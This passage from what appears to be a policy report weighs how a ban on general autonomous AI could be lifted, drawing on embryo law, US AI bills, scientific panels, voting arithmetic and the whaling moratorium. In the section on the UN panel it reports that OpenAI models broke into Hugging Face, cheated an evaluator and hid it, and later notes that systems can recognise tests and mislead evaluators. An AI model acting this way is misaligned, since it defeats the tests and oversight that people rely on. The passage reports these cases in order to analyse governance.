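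Parliament and the regulator had an easier task than they would with AI, for two reasons. Parliament voted on a single purpose and a couple of laboratory techniques, which a member could understand in an afternoon. Clinics also treat patients one at a time, so the regulator could halt treatment after any bad result, whereas a developer can copy an AI system thousands of times in a day. A similar power for general autonomous AI would have to be limited to one specified system in one specified setting to give legislators as clear a question.

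### An American ban on considering the evidence

The United States restricts the same science through a rider, a provision attached to a spending law. Since December 2015, the rider has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from spending money to acknowledge any application for a clinical trial in which researchers intentionally create or modify a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. The agency treats mitochondrial donation as such a change, so the rider covers both it and gene editing.

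The rider's wording matters because a proposed drug trial in the United States may normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only forbidden the agency to act, trials could have gone ahead unexamined. The rider therefore also provides that any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never start.

The rider is formally a sunset clause, since it lapses with each year's spending law, but Congress has kept renewing it inside bills that run to hundreds of pages and that members must pass to keep the government open. The one serious attempt to drop it came in 2019, when a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill. The full committee put it back within weeks. A Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, had announced the first gene-edited babies a few months earlier, so restoring the rider was easy to defend.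 But legislators who wanted mitochondrial donation and opposed gene editing could not vote on one without the other. An annual expiry date forces a real review only if the legislature has to hold a separate vote on the ban.

The rider also prevents the regulator from learning whether the ban is still needed. The FDA cannot review a company's application, however strong the evidence, so it has no assessment to give Congress. American politicians have to rely on evidence from Britain and elsewhere. Even so, the rider did not keep the technique out of reach of American doctors. John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, used it to create an embryo for a couple and had it implanted in Mexico. The couple's son was born in 2016. An AI ban that stopped officials from testing banned systems, even in secure facilities, would likewise keep them from learning whether it was still needed. Developers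 could also avoid it by moving their software abroad, which is easier than moving a patient.

### Consent against expertise

The main argument for leaving the decision to a legislature is consent. Ending a ban on general autonomous AI would expose everybody to a risk that many would refuse, and an elected body has a better claim to accept it for them than a panel of engineers. Legislators can also weigh things a safety test leaves out, such as unemployment, and they can do some of this before the technology is ready. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath pointed to the philosopher Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research. According to the account in Hansard (2026), the committee proposed a limit of 14 days when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two. The limit later became law, giving researchers a clear rule before they could keep embryos alive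 long enough to break it.

Legislatures are slow, and many of their members know little about AI. Senator Adam Schiff, who has sponsored one of the AI bills now before Congress, wondered whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel", and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) he doubted that all his colleagues had been studying the subject. Slowness is a serious weakness when a ban needs tightening to close a loophole, but it does less harm when legislators are deciding whether to end the ban, because the protection stays in place during the delay.

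Lobbying is a problem in either direction. AI companies now offer legislators fully drafted bills. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill, which Hashim (2026) criticized in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* as much weaker than the main bill then before the House, and arguably worse than existing law at stopping the release of a dangerous model. Companies have every right to propose laws, but a criterion for ending the ban would deserve close reading if a company seeking approval had drafted it, and few legislators employ anyone who could do that.

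An agency can hire technical experts, run tests, revise a standard every year and explain its reasons in enough detail for a court to check them. But it lacks a mandate for a decision as large as ending the ban. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how a technical standard can conceal such a decision. It defines an acceptable level of protection as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. An incident counts as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The same test would apply to a risk of human extinction, with no stricter rule for irreversible harm. Whoever applied it would be deciding how much economic growth justifies a given chance of catastrophe.

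Agencies can also be slow. In the Lords debate, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara complained that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has to work through codes that take too long to write and often face legal challenges. An American agency inside a government department is also exposed to political pressure, because the president can usually dismiss the official who signs the finding. If the president wants the ban lifted, requiring an agency finding may do little to prevent it. A required vote in Congress would be more of an obstacle, at least when the other party controls a chamber.

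On this evidence, an agency finding confirmed by the legislature is a suitable way to end the ban completely, while an agency acting alone is suitable for granting small permissions it can withdraw and for tightening the ban. The case for this design rests heavily on one British success, in a country where the government usually commands a majority in the Commons. In the United States, an agency, both chambers of Congress and the president would all have to agree, so the ban would be considerably more likely to stay in place when it should end.

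### The three federal bills

The three bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in December 2026 all rely on an agency finding, but none bans general autonomous AI as a class. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block them in some circumstances. The equivalent of lifting a ban would therefore be an official's decision to allow a particular model.

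Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a ban with permits. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, a developer would need to have an advanced model tested by independent verification organisations and then approved before releasing it. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay unreleased. Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, so no committee has scrutinised it yet.

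The FRONTIER Act has the opposite default. Under the original version, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates to 23 July, a developer could go ahead unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order. Such an order could suspend or restrict a model, even inside the company that made it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this left developers to decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

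The July text also allowed the rules to be relaxed without a vote. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise that figure, or the revenue and spending levels that bring a company under the law. The official would have to review the figures at least every two years, publish the reasons, and wait 180 days before an increase took effect. But only Congress could lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

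The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, gives the government the most power. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In a release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says this emergency power is for "serious and immediate danger". It would be available almost at once, while most other measures would wait 18 months.

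The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. The center could presumably also loosen this partial ban. If Congress wanted a say in that decision, it would have to write one into the bill in a form that satisfied *Chadha*.

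An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would leave Congress to decide how to oversee AI and create a federal testing programme to supply evidence for that decision. The Energy Department would evaluate whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the department would have 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation, which could include licensing or a new agency. Any new licensing system would need an Act of Congress.

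## Scientific panels and their voting rules

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety. A legislature or agency that applied this test would need somebody to find out what scientists think, including those in other countries. An international panel seems the natural choice to certify a consensus. Governments have set up such panels for AI and for the climate, but only to describe the evidence, and none has had to announce that a ban may end.

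### How a panel could find a consensus

The simplest method is a survey. Finke suggests asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which remedies look promising, though he expects contradictory answers and no clear majority at present. Answers also depend on wording. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked one group how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and the median answer was 10%, even though the second outcome is one case of the first and so can't be more likely.

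A panel can instead assess the published research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) grades its findings on both the strength of the evidence and the extent of expert agreement, so a finding based on thin evidence cannot get the top grade even if experts agree. It also defines some of its terms as probabilities, such as "very likely" (at least 90%) and "virtually certain" (at least 99%). In 2001 the IPCC called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It moved to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on the climate "unequivocal". The physical laws governing the climate stayed the same over those twenty years. AI developers replace their systems every few months, so a panel that worked at this pace would become confident about systems that were no longer in use.

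The third method is a vote among the panel's members. A vote quickly produces a definite answer, but its value depends on the voting rule and on where the members get their evidence.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The call drew over 2,600 applications, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

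The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but it approved the panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2 in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (Euronews, 2026). According to Inquirer Plus, an American representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies."

The panel's reports must summarise existing research, stay out of military matters, and be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may not recommend that governments adopt, keep or lift a ban. It could arguably still report that a written exit criterion had been met, since that would be a finding of fact, but nobody has asked it to.

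The panel came close to a verdict in its first two publications. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A legislator could fairly read these statements to mean that it is too early to end a ban.

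The second publication, in September, was a brief on the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the models had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it describes safety practices from aviation and nuclear power without recommending any. The panel explains in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. That position is reasonable for a scientific briefing, but a certifier with the same evidence would have to answer yes or no.

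The brief did show that an international panel can work fast, since it came out about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. United Nations University (2025) had argued that AI needs quicker reporting than traditional panels have managed. But Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

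It is also unclear what counts as agreement among the panel's 40 members. The preliminary report represents "a broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point in it. Readers cannot tell whether 25 or 39 members supported a particular finding. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it handles minority views. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on rules of procedure and left the panel's leaders to write them.

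### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio also chairs this report. Advisers from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN comment on drafts, according to the UK government. Under procedures that the UK government published for an earlier edition, the chair seeks consensus among the advisers and makes the final decision if they cannot reach it. The report can note dissenting views.

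This procedure suits a report, because somebody can always finish it and readers can see where the experts disagree. It is poorly suited to certification, where the finding would rest on one person's judgement and governments that disliked it could dismiss it by attacking that person.

The two AI bodies also do not independently confirm each other's findings. They share a leader, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for one of its main points, that evidence about AI may arrive too late for governments to act. If both bodies declared a system safe, the second declaration would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

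### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

Scientists write the IPCC's full reports, but governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Delegates from the panel's 195 member countries can propose changes to any sentence, and the scientists can object if a change contradicts the full report. The delegates try to reach consensus. If they fail, they must explain their differing views and, on request, record them.

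A government that has approved every sentence cannot easily disown the result later. But governments use the process to remove what they find awkward. The full report on cutting emissions includes figures that group countries' emissions by income, but governments deleted them from the summary in Berlin in 2014. The process is also slow. Oweke puts a full assessment cycle at six to seven years and thinks approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized.

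If this procedure were applied to an AI ban, every government would have power over the scientific finding as well as any vote it had on the law. A country behind in AI could resist a sentence stating that developers had made the technology safe, and a country ahead could resist a sentence stating that they had not. The likely result is a vague compromise, which would be tolerable in a summary but useless for deciding whether to end the ban.

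### What each would need in order to certify

The UN panel is probably the easiest of the three to adapt, because it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Governments could give it a written criterion to apply. It would need the power to inspect systems and commission tests, since its present mandate covers only existing research. It would need a technical staff, because its members are scattered around the world and meet mostly online. It would also need a published voting rule and permission to consider military systems, which can be as general and autonomous as civilian ones. Governments would have to act soon, since the General Assembly may decide during a review at its 2027–28 session whether the panel continues.

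The Safety Report would need a legal mandate, access to AI systems, and a decision rule that does not give the chair the final say. The IPCC's procedure would need a much shorter cycle, and governments would have to accept the scientific finding unchanged and vote only on how to respond.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, countries can ask for exemptions to keep using a banned chemical. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel checks each request against written criteria. The use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and there must be no feasible alternative. The panel makes a recommendation and the member countries decide. For years they allowed limited production of chlorofluorocarbons for asthma inhalers in this way. The panel's job was manageable because it could check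 whether a substitute inhaler existed, but there is no comparably simple way to check whether an AI system will stay under control.

### How confident a certifier should be

Let p be the probability that lifting the ban is safe, B the benefit of a correct lift, and H the harm of a wrongful one. Lifting then has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger only if

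p > H / (H + B).

If wrongly lifting the ban would do 99 times as much harm as correctly lifting it would do good, the probability p that lifting it is correct must exceed 0.99, the level the IPCC calls "virtually certain". The threshold falls to 0.9 if the harm is nine times the benefit and rises to 0.999 if it is 999 times.

The formula treats the choice as final. In practice, a panel that refuses can reconsider a year later, so refusal often forfeits less than B, and the threshold should be higher. The formula also requires someone to measure harm and benefit on the same scale. That is a value judgement, so the deciding authority should set the threshold and the panel should report whether the evidence meets it.

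### Fifteen independent votes

Suppose a panel has 15 members. Each votes "safe" 80% of the time when the system is safe and 30% of the time when it is not. They judge independently, and before the vote the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how well experts judge such systems.

If each member votes "safe" with probability q, the chance of at least k "safe" votes is the sum of C(15, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)¹⁵⁻ⁱ for every i from k to 15, where C(15, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 15 members. Setting q to 0.8 gives the chance of correctly lifting the ban, and setting it to 0.3 gives the chance of wrongly lifting it. If the two cases are equally likely before the vote, confidence that a decision to lift is correct equals the first chance divided by the sum of the two. The last column of the table adds a shared mistake, explained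 below.

| Votes needed | Chance of lifting if safe | Chance of lifting if unsafe | Confidence after a lift | Confidence with a 10% shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (majority) | 99.6% | 5.0% | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 (two thirds) | 93.9% | 0.37% | 99.6% | 90.1% |
| 12 (four fifths) | 64.8% | 0.009% | 99.99% | 86.6% |
| 15 (unanimity) | 3.5% | 0.0000014% | Over 99.99% | 26.0% |

A simple majority almost never keeps a safe system banned, but a system it approves has a 95% probability of being safe, short of the required 99%. The rule is least reliable in close votes. A safe system would get 12 votes on average and an unsafe one between four and five, so an 8–7 vote for approval is more likely with an unsafe system. After such a vote, the probability that the system is safe is 28%, lower than before the vote.

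Twelve votes are strong enough evidence of safety to justify lifting the ban. A sceptic who started with only a 10% belief that the system was safe would be 99.9% confident after a panel that required twelve votes lifted the ban. But the panel would refuse a safe system about 35% of the time. Requiring eleven votes would work nearly as well, because an exact 11–4 split would justify 99.7% confidence in safety, while an exact 10–5 split would justify only 97%. Unanimity is a very poor rule because it would keep a safe system banned more than 96% of the time.

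Strict voting rules matter more if a developer can keep applying. If the panel judged afresh each time, an unsafe system submitted ten times would have a 40% chance of being approved at least once under majority rule, and about a 0.1% chance under the 12-vote rule.

### Why a higher threshold does not cure a shared mistake

These results assume that members make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all 15 wrongly vote "safe" on an unsafe system. The 12-vote rule would then lift the ban for about 100 of every 1,000 unsafe systems and 648 of every 1,000 safe ones. Confidence that a system is safe after the ban is lifted would fall from 99.99% to about 87%. The sceptic who started at 10% would reach only 42%.

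Requiring unanimity does far worse, because a unanimous vote that a system is safe would be right only 26% of the time. Fifteen members who are each right about a safe system 80% of the time will rarely all agree, so only 35 of every 1,000 safe systems get a unanimous vote. The shared mistake leads the panel to vote unanimously for 100 of every 1,000 unsafe systems.

That result is extreme because the mistake is assumed to sway every member. A milder assumption is that the mistake makes an unsafe system look exactly like a safe one, so each member votes "safe" 80% of the time. The unsafe system then passes as often as a safe one would, and confidence cannot exceed 1 / 1.1, or about 91%, however many votes the rule requires. To reach 99% from even odds, the chance of a shared mistake has to be about 1% or less.

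There is good reason to expect panel members to make the same mistakes about AI. The UN panel warned in its preliminary report that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results. Members who relied on the same test results would all be fooled, and only when the system was unsafe. Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel for relying heavily on evidence from developers, or from sources close to them, after warning that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves. A certifier worried about shared mistakes would gain more from a second team of testers with its own methods than from a stricter voting rule.

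### Voting rules that governments use

Most international bodies that vote on restrictions are made up of governments, which vote according to their interests and alliances as well as the facts, so the arithmetic for independent experts does not apply to these bodies. Their voting rules mainly determine whose consent a decision needs.

The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 41 member states and needs the votes of two thirds of them, or 28, to decide matters of substance. In July 2020 it adopted a decision on Syria's use of chemical weapons with 29 votes in favour, three against and nine abstentions. The decision would have failed if two supporters had abstained. The organisation's full conference also requires two thirds, but only of the states that vote for or against. In April 2021 it suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with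 34 abstentions. Those 87 votes were 85% of the votes cast but came from fewer than half of the treaty's 193 members, so the motion would have failed under the council's rule.

The Montreal Protocol uses a double majority when its members cannot reach consensus on adjusting the limits for chemicals it already covers. Two-thirds of the countries voting must approve the change, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The change then binds even countries that voted against it. The original 1987 text required the winning side to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured large users. In practice the members have made these adjustments by consensus, but each group knows that the other cannot outvote it.

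An AI treaty could require separate majorities of the countries that host leading AI developers and of those that do not. This would prevent the host countries from accepting a risk on everyone's behalf, and the other countries from imposing a ban with increasingly strict terms that every host opposed. A single high threshold, such as the three-quarters majority that the whaling commission requires, does not guarantee either protection.

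The UN Security Council has a stricter rule still, requiring nine votes out of 15 and no vote against from any of its five permanent members. The effect of a veto depends on whether a ban continues or ends by default. If it continues, a veto can prevent the ban from being lifted wrongly, but can also keep it in place after it should have ended. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990 with no expiry date, and in 1991 it resolved that the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its prohibited weapons programmes. The United States or Britain could veto any such agreement, and American officials made clear that they wanted sanctions to stay while Saddam Hussein was in power.

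The Security Council relaxed the sanctions to let Iraq sell oil for food and medicine, but it ended most of them only in May 2003, after the invasion. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq was partly to blame for the delay, because it had obstructed inspectors and hidden records. Still, a government with a veto could add its own condition to the written exit criterion, and the United States and China could do the same if each held a veto on the council that Scher and colleagues propose.

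### Abstentions, dissents and the wording of the question

A scientific panel also has to decide how to count abstentions. The European Union's AI Act has a scientific panel, which met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The panel adopts its rules of procedure by simple majority, and the rules must cover voting, including by "silence procedure" (European Commission, *Scientific panel of independent experts*, 2025). Under a silence procedure, a proposal usually passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This is convenient for routine business, but in a vote on lifting a ban it would count as supporters any members who were unsure or too busy to reply.

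Requiring 12 votes out of the full membership of 15 has the opposite effect, because an abstention then counts against lifting the ban. This is appropriate when wrongly lifting the ban is the worse error, but it causes problems if members must recuse themselves over a conflict of interest. With three members absent, the other 12 must all vote to lift, and a safe system's chance of approval falls from 65% to about 7%. The panel would therefore need substitutes for recused members.

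Published dissents would help the deciding authority judge how much weight to give a panel's vote. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed, before the UN panel existed, that an advisory council approve its reports by consensus, or by two thirds if necessary, with dissenting opinions noted. A dissenter who names a test that the system failed gives legislators something specific to ask about. If a shared mistake would sway every member, a 12–3 vote is also much better evidence of safety than a 15–0 vote. Publishing names could expose members to pressure from employers or governments, so a panel might publish only the vote count and the written reasons.

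Voting rules don't help if the panel votes on the wrong question. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration asked outside advisers about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Among other questions, it asked whether a particular trial could reasonably be treated as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten advisers voted no, none voted yes, and one was uncertain. The following June the agency approved the drug because it reduced a protein in the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the advisers to vote on that reasoning. Three of them resigned, and in 2024 the manufacturer announced that it would stop selling the drug.

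The agency could do this because it chose the questions and was free to ignore the answers. A government that wanted to end an AI ban could likewise ask a panel whether a new system was safer than its predecessor, get an honest and unanimous yes, and present it as scientific support for lifting the ban. Writing the question into the statute or treaty before any developer applies would make that harder.

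## Treaty bodies and the commercial whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling is the closest precedent for a worldwide ban that can be lifted on scientific grounds. Governments adopted it in 1982 and agreed to reassess it by 1990, and it is still in force. The commission's scientists produced a method for allowing some whaling safely, but its members have declined to use it for more than thirty years. This is roughly the reverse of the aducanumab case, in which an American agency approved a drug after its scientific advisers had declined to support it.

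### One vote each, and three quarters to change a limit

The commission comes from a 1946 treaty, whose English text appears in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946). Any country may join, whether or not it hunts whales or has a coast, and each member has one vote. Most decisions require a simple majority of those voting, but changes to the Schedule, the binding annex that contains the catch limits, require three quarters. Such changes must be "based on scientific findings" and must take account of the interests of the whaling industry and its customers.

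The scientific findings come from a Scientific Committee of up to 200 whale biologists, many of them nominated by governments, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The committee advises the commission, which makes the decisions. When governments first proposed a moratorium in 1972, the committee agreed that science did not justify a blanket ban. Ten years later the commission adopted one anyway, by 25 votes to 7 with five abstentions.

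Paragraph 10(e) of the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) sets commercial catch limits at zero for the 1985–86 season "and thereafter". It also commits the commission to keep the provision under review "based upon the best scientific advice", to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990, and to "consider modification".

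Because of the word "thereafter", the ban continues unless three quarters of those voting agree to change it. If the same 32 countries had voted again the next day, any nine of them could have kept the ban in force. In June 2006 the commission declared by 33 votes to 32 that the moratorium was "no longer necessary", as Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* reported. The declaration did not affect the limits, because changing the Schedule would have required 49 of the 65 votes.

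The ban would have been much less secure if it had needed a new three-quarters vote to continue. In 2024 the members voted 37 to 12, with eight abstentions, for a resolution that supported continuing the moratorium, which would have been just enough. The three-quarters requirement also obstructs new protection. At the same meeting, a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed with 40 votes to 14, or 74%.

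### How the scientists' procedure sets a catch limit

Before the moratorium, the commission set limits with a method that required more knowledge of whale stocks than scientists had. The committee spent about eight years on a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure, designed to be safe even with poor data. It tested several candidates on simulated whale populations and in 1991 chose one by a scientist named Cooke, according to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Documentation of CLA*.

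The procedure uses two kinds of data: records of past catches, and surveys of how many whales there are now. A computer program considers many combinations of population size, growth rate and survey error, and gives more weight to the combinations that fit the data. For each one it calculates an annual limit:

limit = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P

P is the present number of whales, D is that number as a fraction of the population before whaling began, and μ measures how fast the population can grow. If D is 0.54 or less, the limit is zero. If 8,000 whales remain of an original 10,000 and μ is 0.02, the limit is 3 × 0.02 × 0.26 × 8,000, or about 125 whales a year. The limit falls to about 22 with 6,000 whales left, and to zero with 5,400.

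The program then ranks the limits from all the combinations and picks one slightly below the middle, with about 41% of the weight beneath it. This lowers the catch limit when less is known about the whales. Without any surveys, the program treats every value of D from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so 54% of the weight falls on a limit of zero and the program picks zero. If eight years pass without a new survey, the limit falls in steps to zero.

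Hammond and Donovan describe how the committee tested the procedure in simulations with errors in the catch records, the surveys and the assumptions about how whale populations grow. The simulations had to cover long periods because populations under the procedure settle very slowly. In *A note on tuning the Catch Limit Algorithm for commercial baleen whaling*, Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2008) proposed simulating 300 years of management.

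An AI certifier could borrow two of these ideas by granting smaller permissions when it has less evidence and letting a permission lapse unless somebody renews the evidence.

### Accepted, but not used

In 1993 the committee unanimously recommended the procedure, but the commission declined to adopt it at its meeting in Kyoto. The committee's chair, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned. According to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he said that the commission's reasons had nothing to do with science and complained that it had treated a unanimous recommendation "with contempt". He also pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium. Members would still have had to agree on whether whalers could kill humanely and on how international observers would check their catches.

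The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted the procedure a year later as the "main scientific component" of a larger scheme, but barred anyone from applying it until the whole scheme was in the Schedule. The missing parts included inspectors, observers and arrangements to keep total catches within the limits. These were needed because the procedure can tolerate some errors in catch records but cannot stop a fleet from killing more whales than its limit allows. The resolution records that the Soviet Union had substantially under-reported its catches, including blue, humpback and right whales.

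Adding the scheme to the Schedule would also require three quarters of the votes. A working group was still trying to complete the scheme in 2005, and in 2007 the commission recognised that the talks had reached an impasse. By then the conditions for lifting the ban had grown from an assessment of whale stocks to a full system of international enforcement, which no member was obliged to help finish.

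### How Norway, Iceland and Japan kept whaling

Under the 1946 treaty, a government that objects to a change in the Schedule within a set period, normally 90 days, is not bound by it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Norway never did, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

Iceland did not object in time. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept paragraph 10(e). It promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, and not to allow it after that while talks on the management scheme were making progress. The second promise would lapse if the commission finished the scheme and then failed to lift the moratorium "within a reasonable time". In effect, Iceland set its own condition for ending the ban and would itself judge whether that condition had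 been met. Eighteen governments objected to the reservation, but Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Japan withdrew its objection in stages by 1988, after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. It then relied on Article VIII of the treaty, which lets any government grant its nationals permits to kill whales for scientific research and decide how many they may kill. The article also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, so Japan could lawfully sell the meat.

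### The 2014 judgment and its test

In 2010 Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice over JARPA II, an Antarctic research programme that planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. The court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). It asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The test was objective, so Japan could not satisfy it by showing that it sincerely believed in the research. The court declined to define "scientific research" or to settle any question of whaling policy.

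The judges accepted that JARPA II was broadly scientific, but found that Japan had not justified killing so many whales. Japan had barely examined whether it could get the same information without killing them. It caught far fewer whales than planned, and no humpbacks, but kept the same research aims. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which dealt with those aims.

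The judgment had narrow effects. Payne's *Australia v. Japan* (2014) explained that it did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific, or Norway or Iceland. UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) reported that Japan would comply, and Japan did stop killing whales in the Antarctic for a season. In 2015 it started a new programme there with a target of 333 minke whales. It also withdrew its consent to the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea, which made a similar case much harder to bring.

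An AI ban would need a research exemption too, and the court's test would suit it well. A reviewer could ask why a project needs a model of a given size and whether a smaller one would be enough. But the judgment came more than eight years after JARPA II began. For research that might cause irreversible harm, an outside body would have to apply the test before the work started.

### Japan's departure and the position in 2026

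At the commission's 2018 meeting in Brazil, Japan proposed a new committee on sustainable whaling and an easier voting rule for changes to the Schedule. Members rejected the package by 41 votes to 27 and passed a declaration that reaffirmed the moratorium. The treaty allows any member to leave with about six months' notice, and Japan did so on 30 June 2019. It began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

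Japan sets its catch limits with the procedure that the commission accepted but never used. *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, by Japan's RMP Team, describes the calculation. It aims for populations of about 60% of their original size, while the commission's version aims for more than 70%. Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, so its departure ended the hunt that had caused most of the conflict.

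The moratorium survived another challenge this autumn. All 89 members attended the commission's meeting in Hobart, Australia, where Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a way to resume commercial whaling. Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that the draft was withdrawn on the last day. The campaign group OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution* links the country's position to Japanese aid, which Antigua's own commissioner put at more than $200 million over two decades. If aid does influence votes, opening membership to every country has given wealthy governments on either side a way to gain votes.

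Iceland may soon stop whaling. Its whalers had killed 80 fin whales by September 2026, out of a quota of 150, according to *Iceland towards ban on whaling* (Williams, 2026). But the government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently, and it has a majority in parliament. If the bill passes, Norway and Japan would be the only countries still hunting whales commercially, according to Reuters' *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026).

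Despite its gaps, the ban seems to have protected whales. In *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), the Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against whaling, counted more than 44,000 whales killed by the three countries between 1986 and August 2024, or about 1,150 a year. Whalers killed nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s. The moratorium did not cause all of this fall, since catches had already dropped substantially before 1982 and demand for whale meat has shrunk.

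### Was the ban wrongly kept?

Hammond complained that governments kept the ban for reasons they had not written into it. Paragraph 10(e) mentions only whale stocks and scientific advice, and the treaty's stated purpose includes the "orderly development of the whaling industry". Yet in *The International Whaling Commission*, the UK Government opposed all whaling except limited hunting by aboriginal communities. No survey or inspection scheme could have satisfied a government with that policy. In 2024 Antigua and Barbuda argued that the moratorium was meant to be temporary and that the commission had never completed the review it promised.

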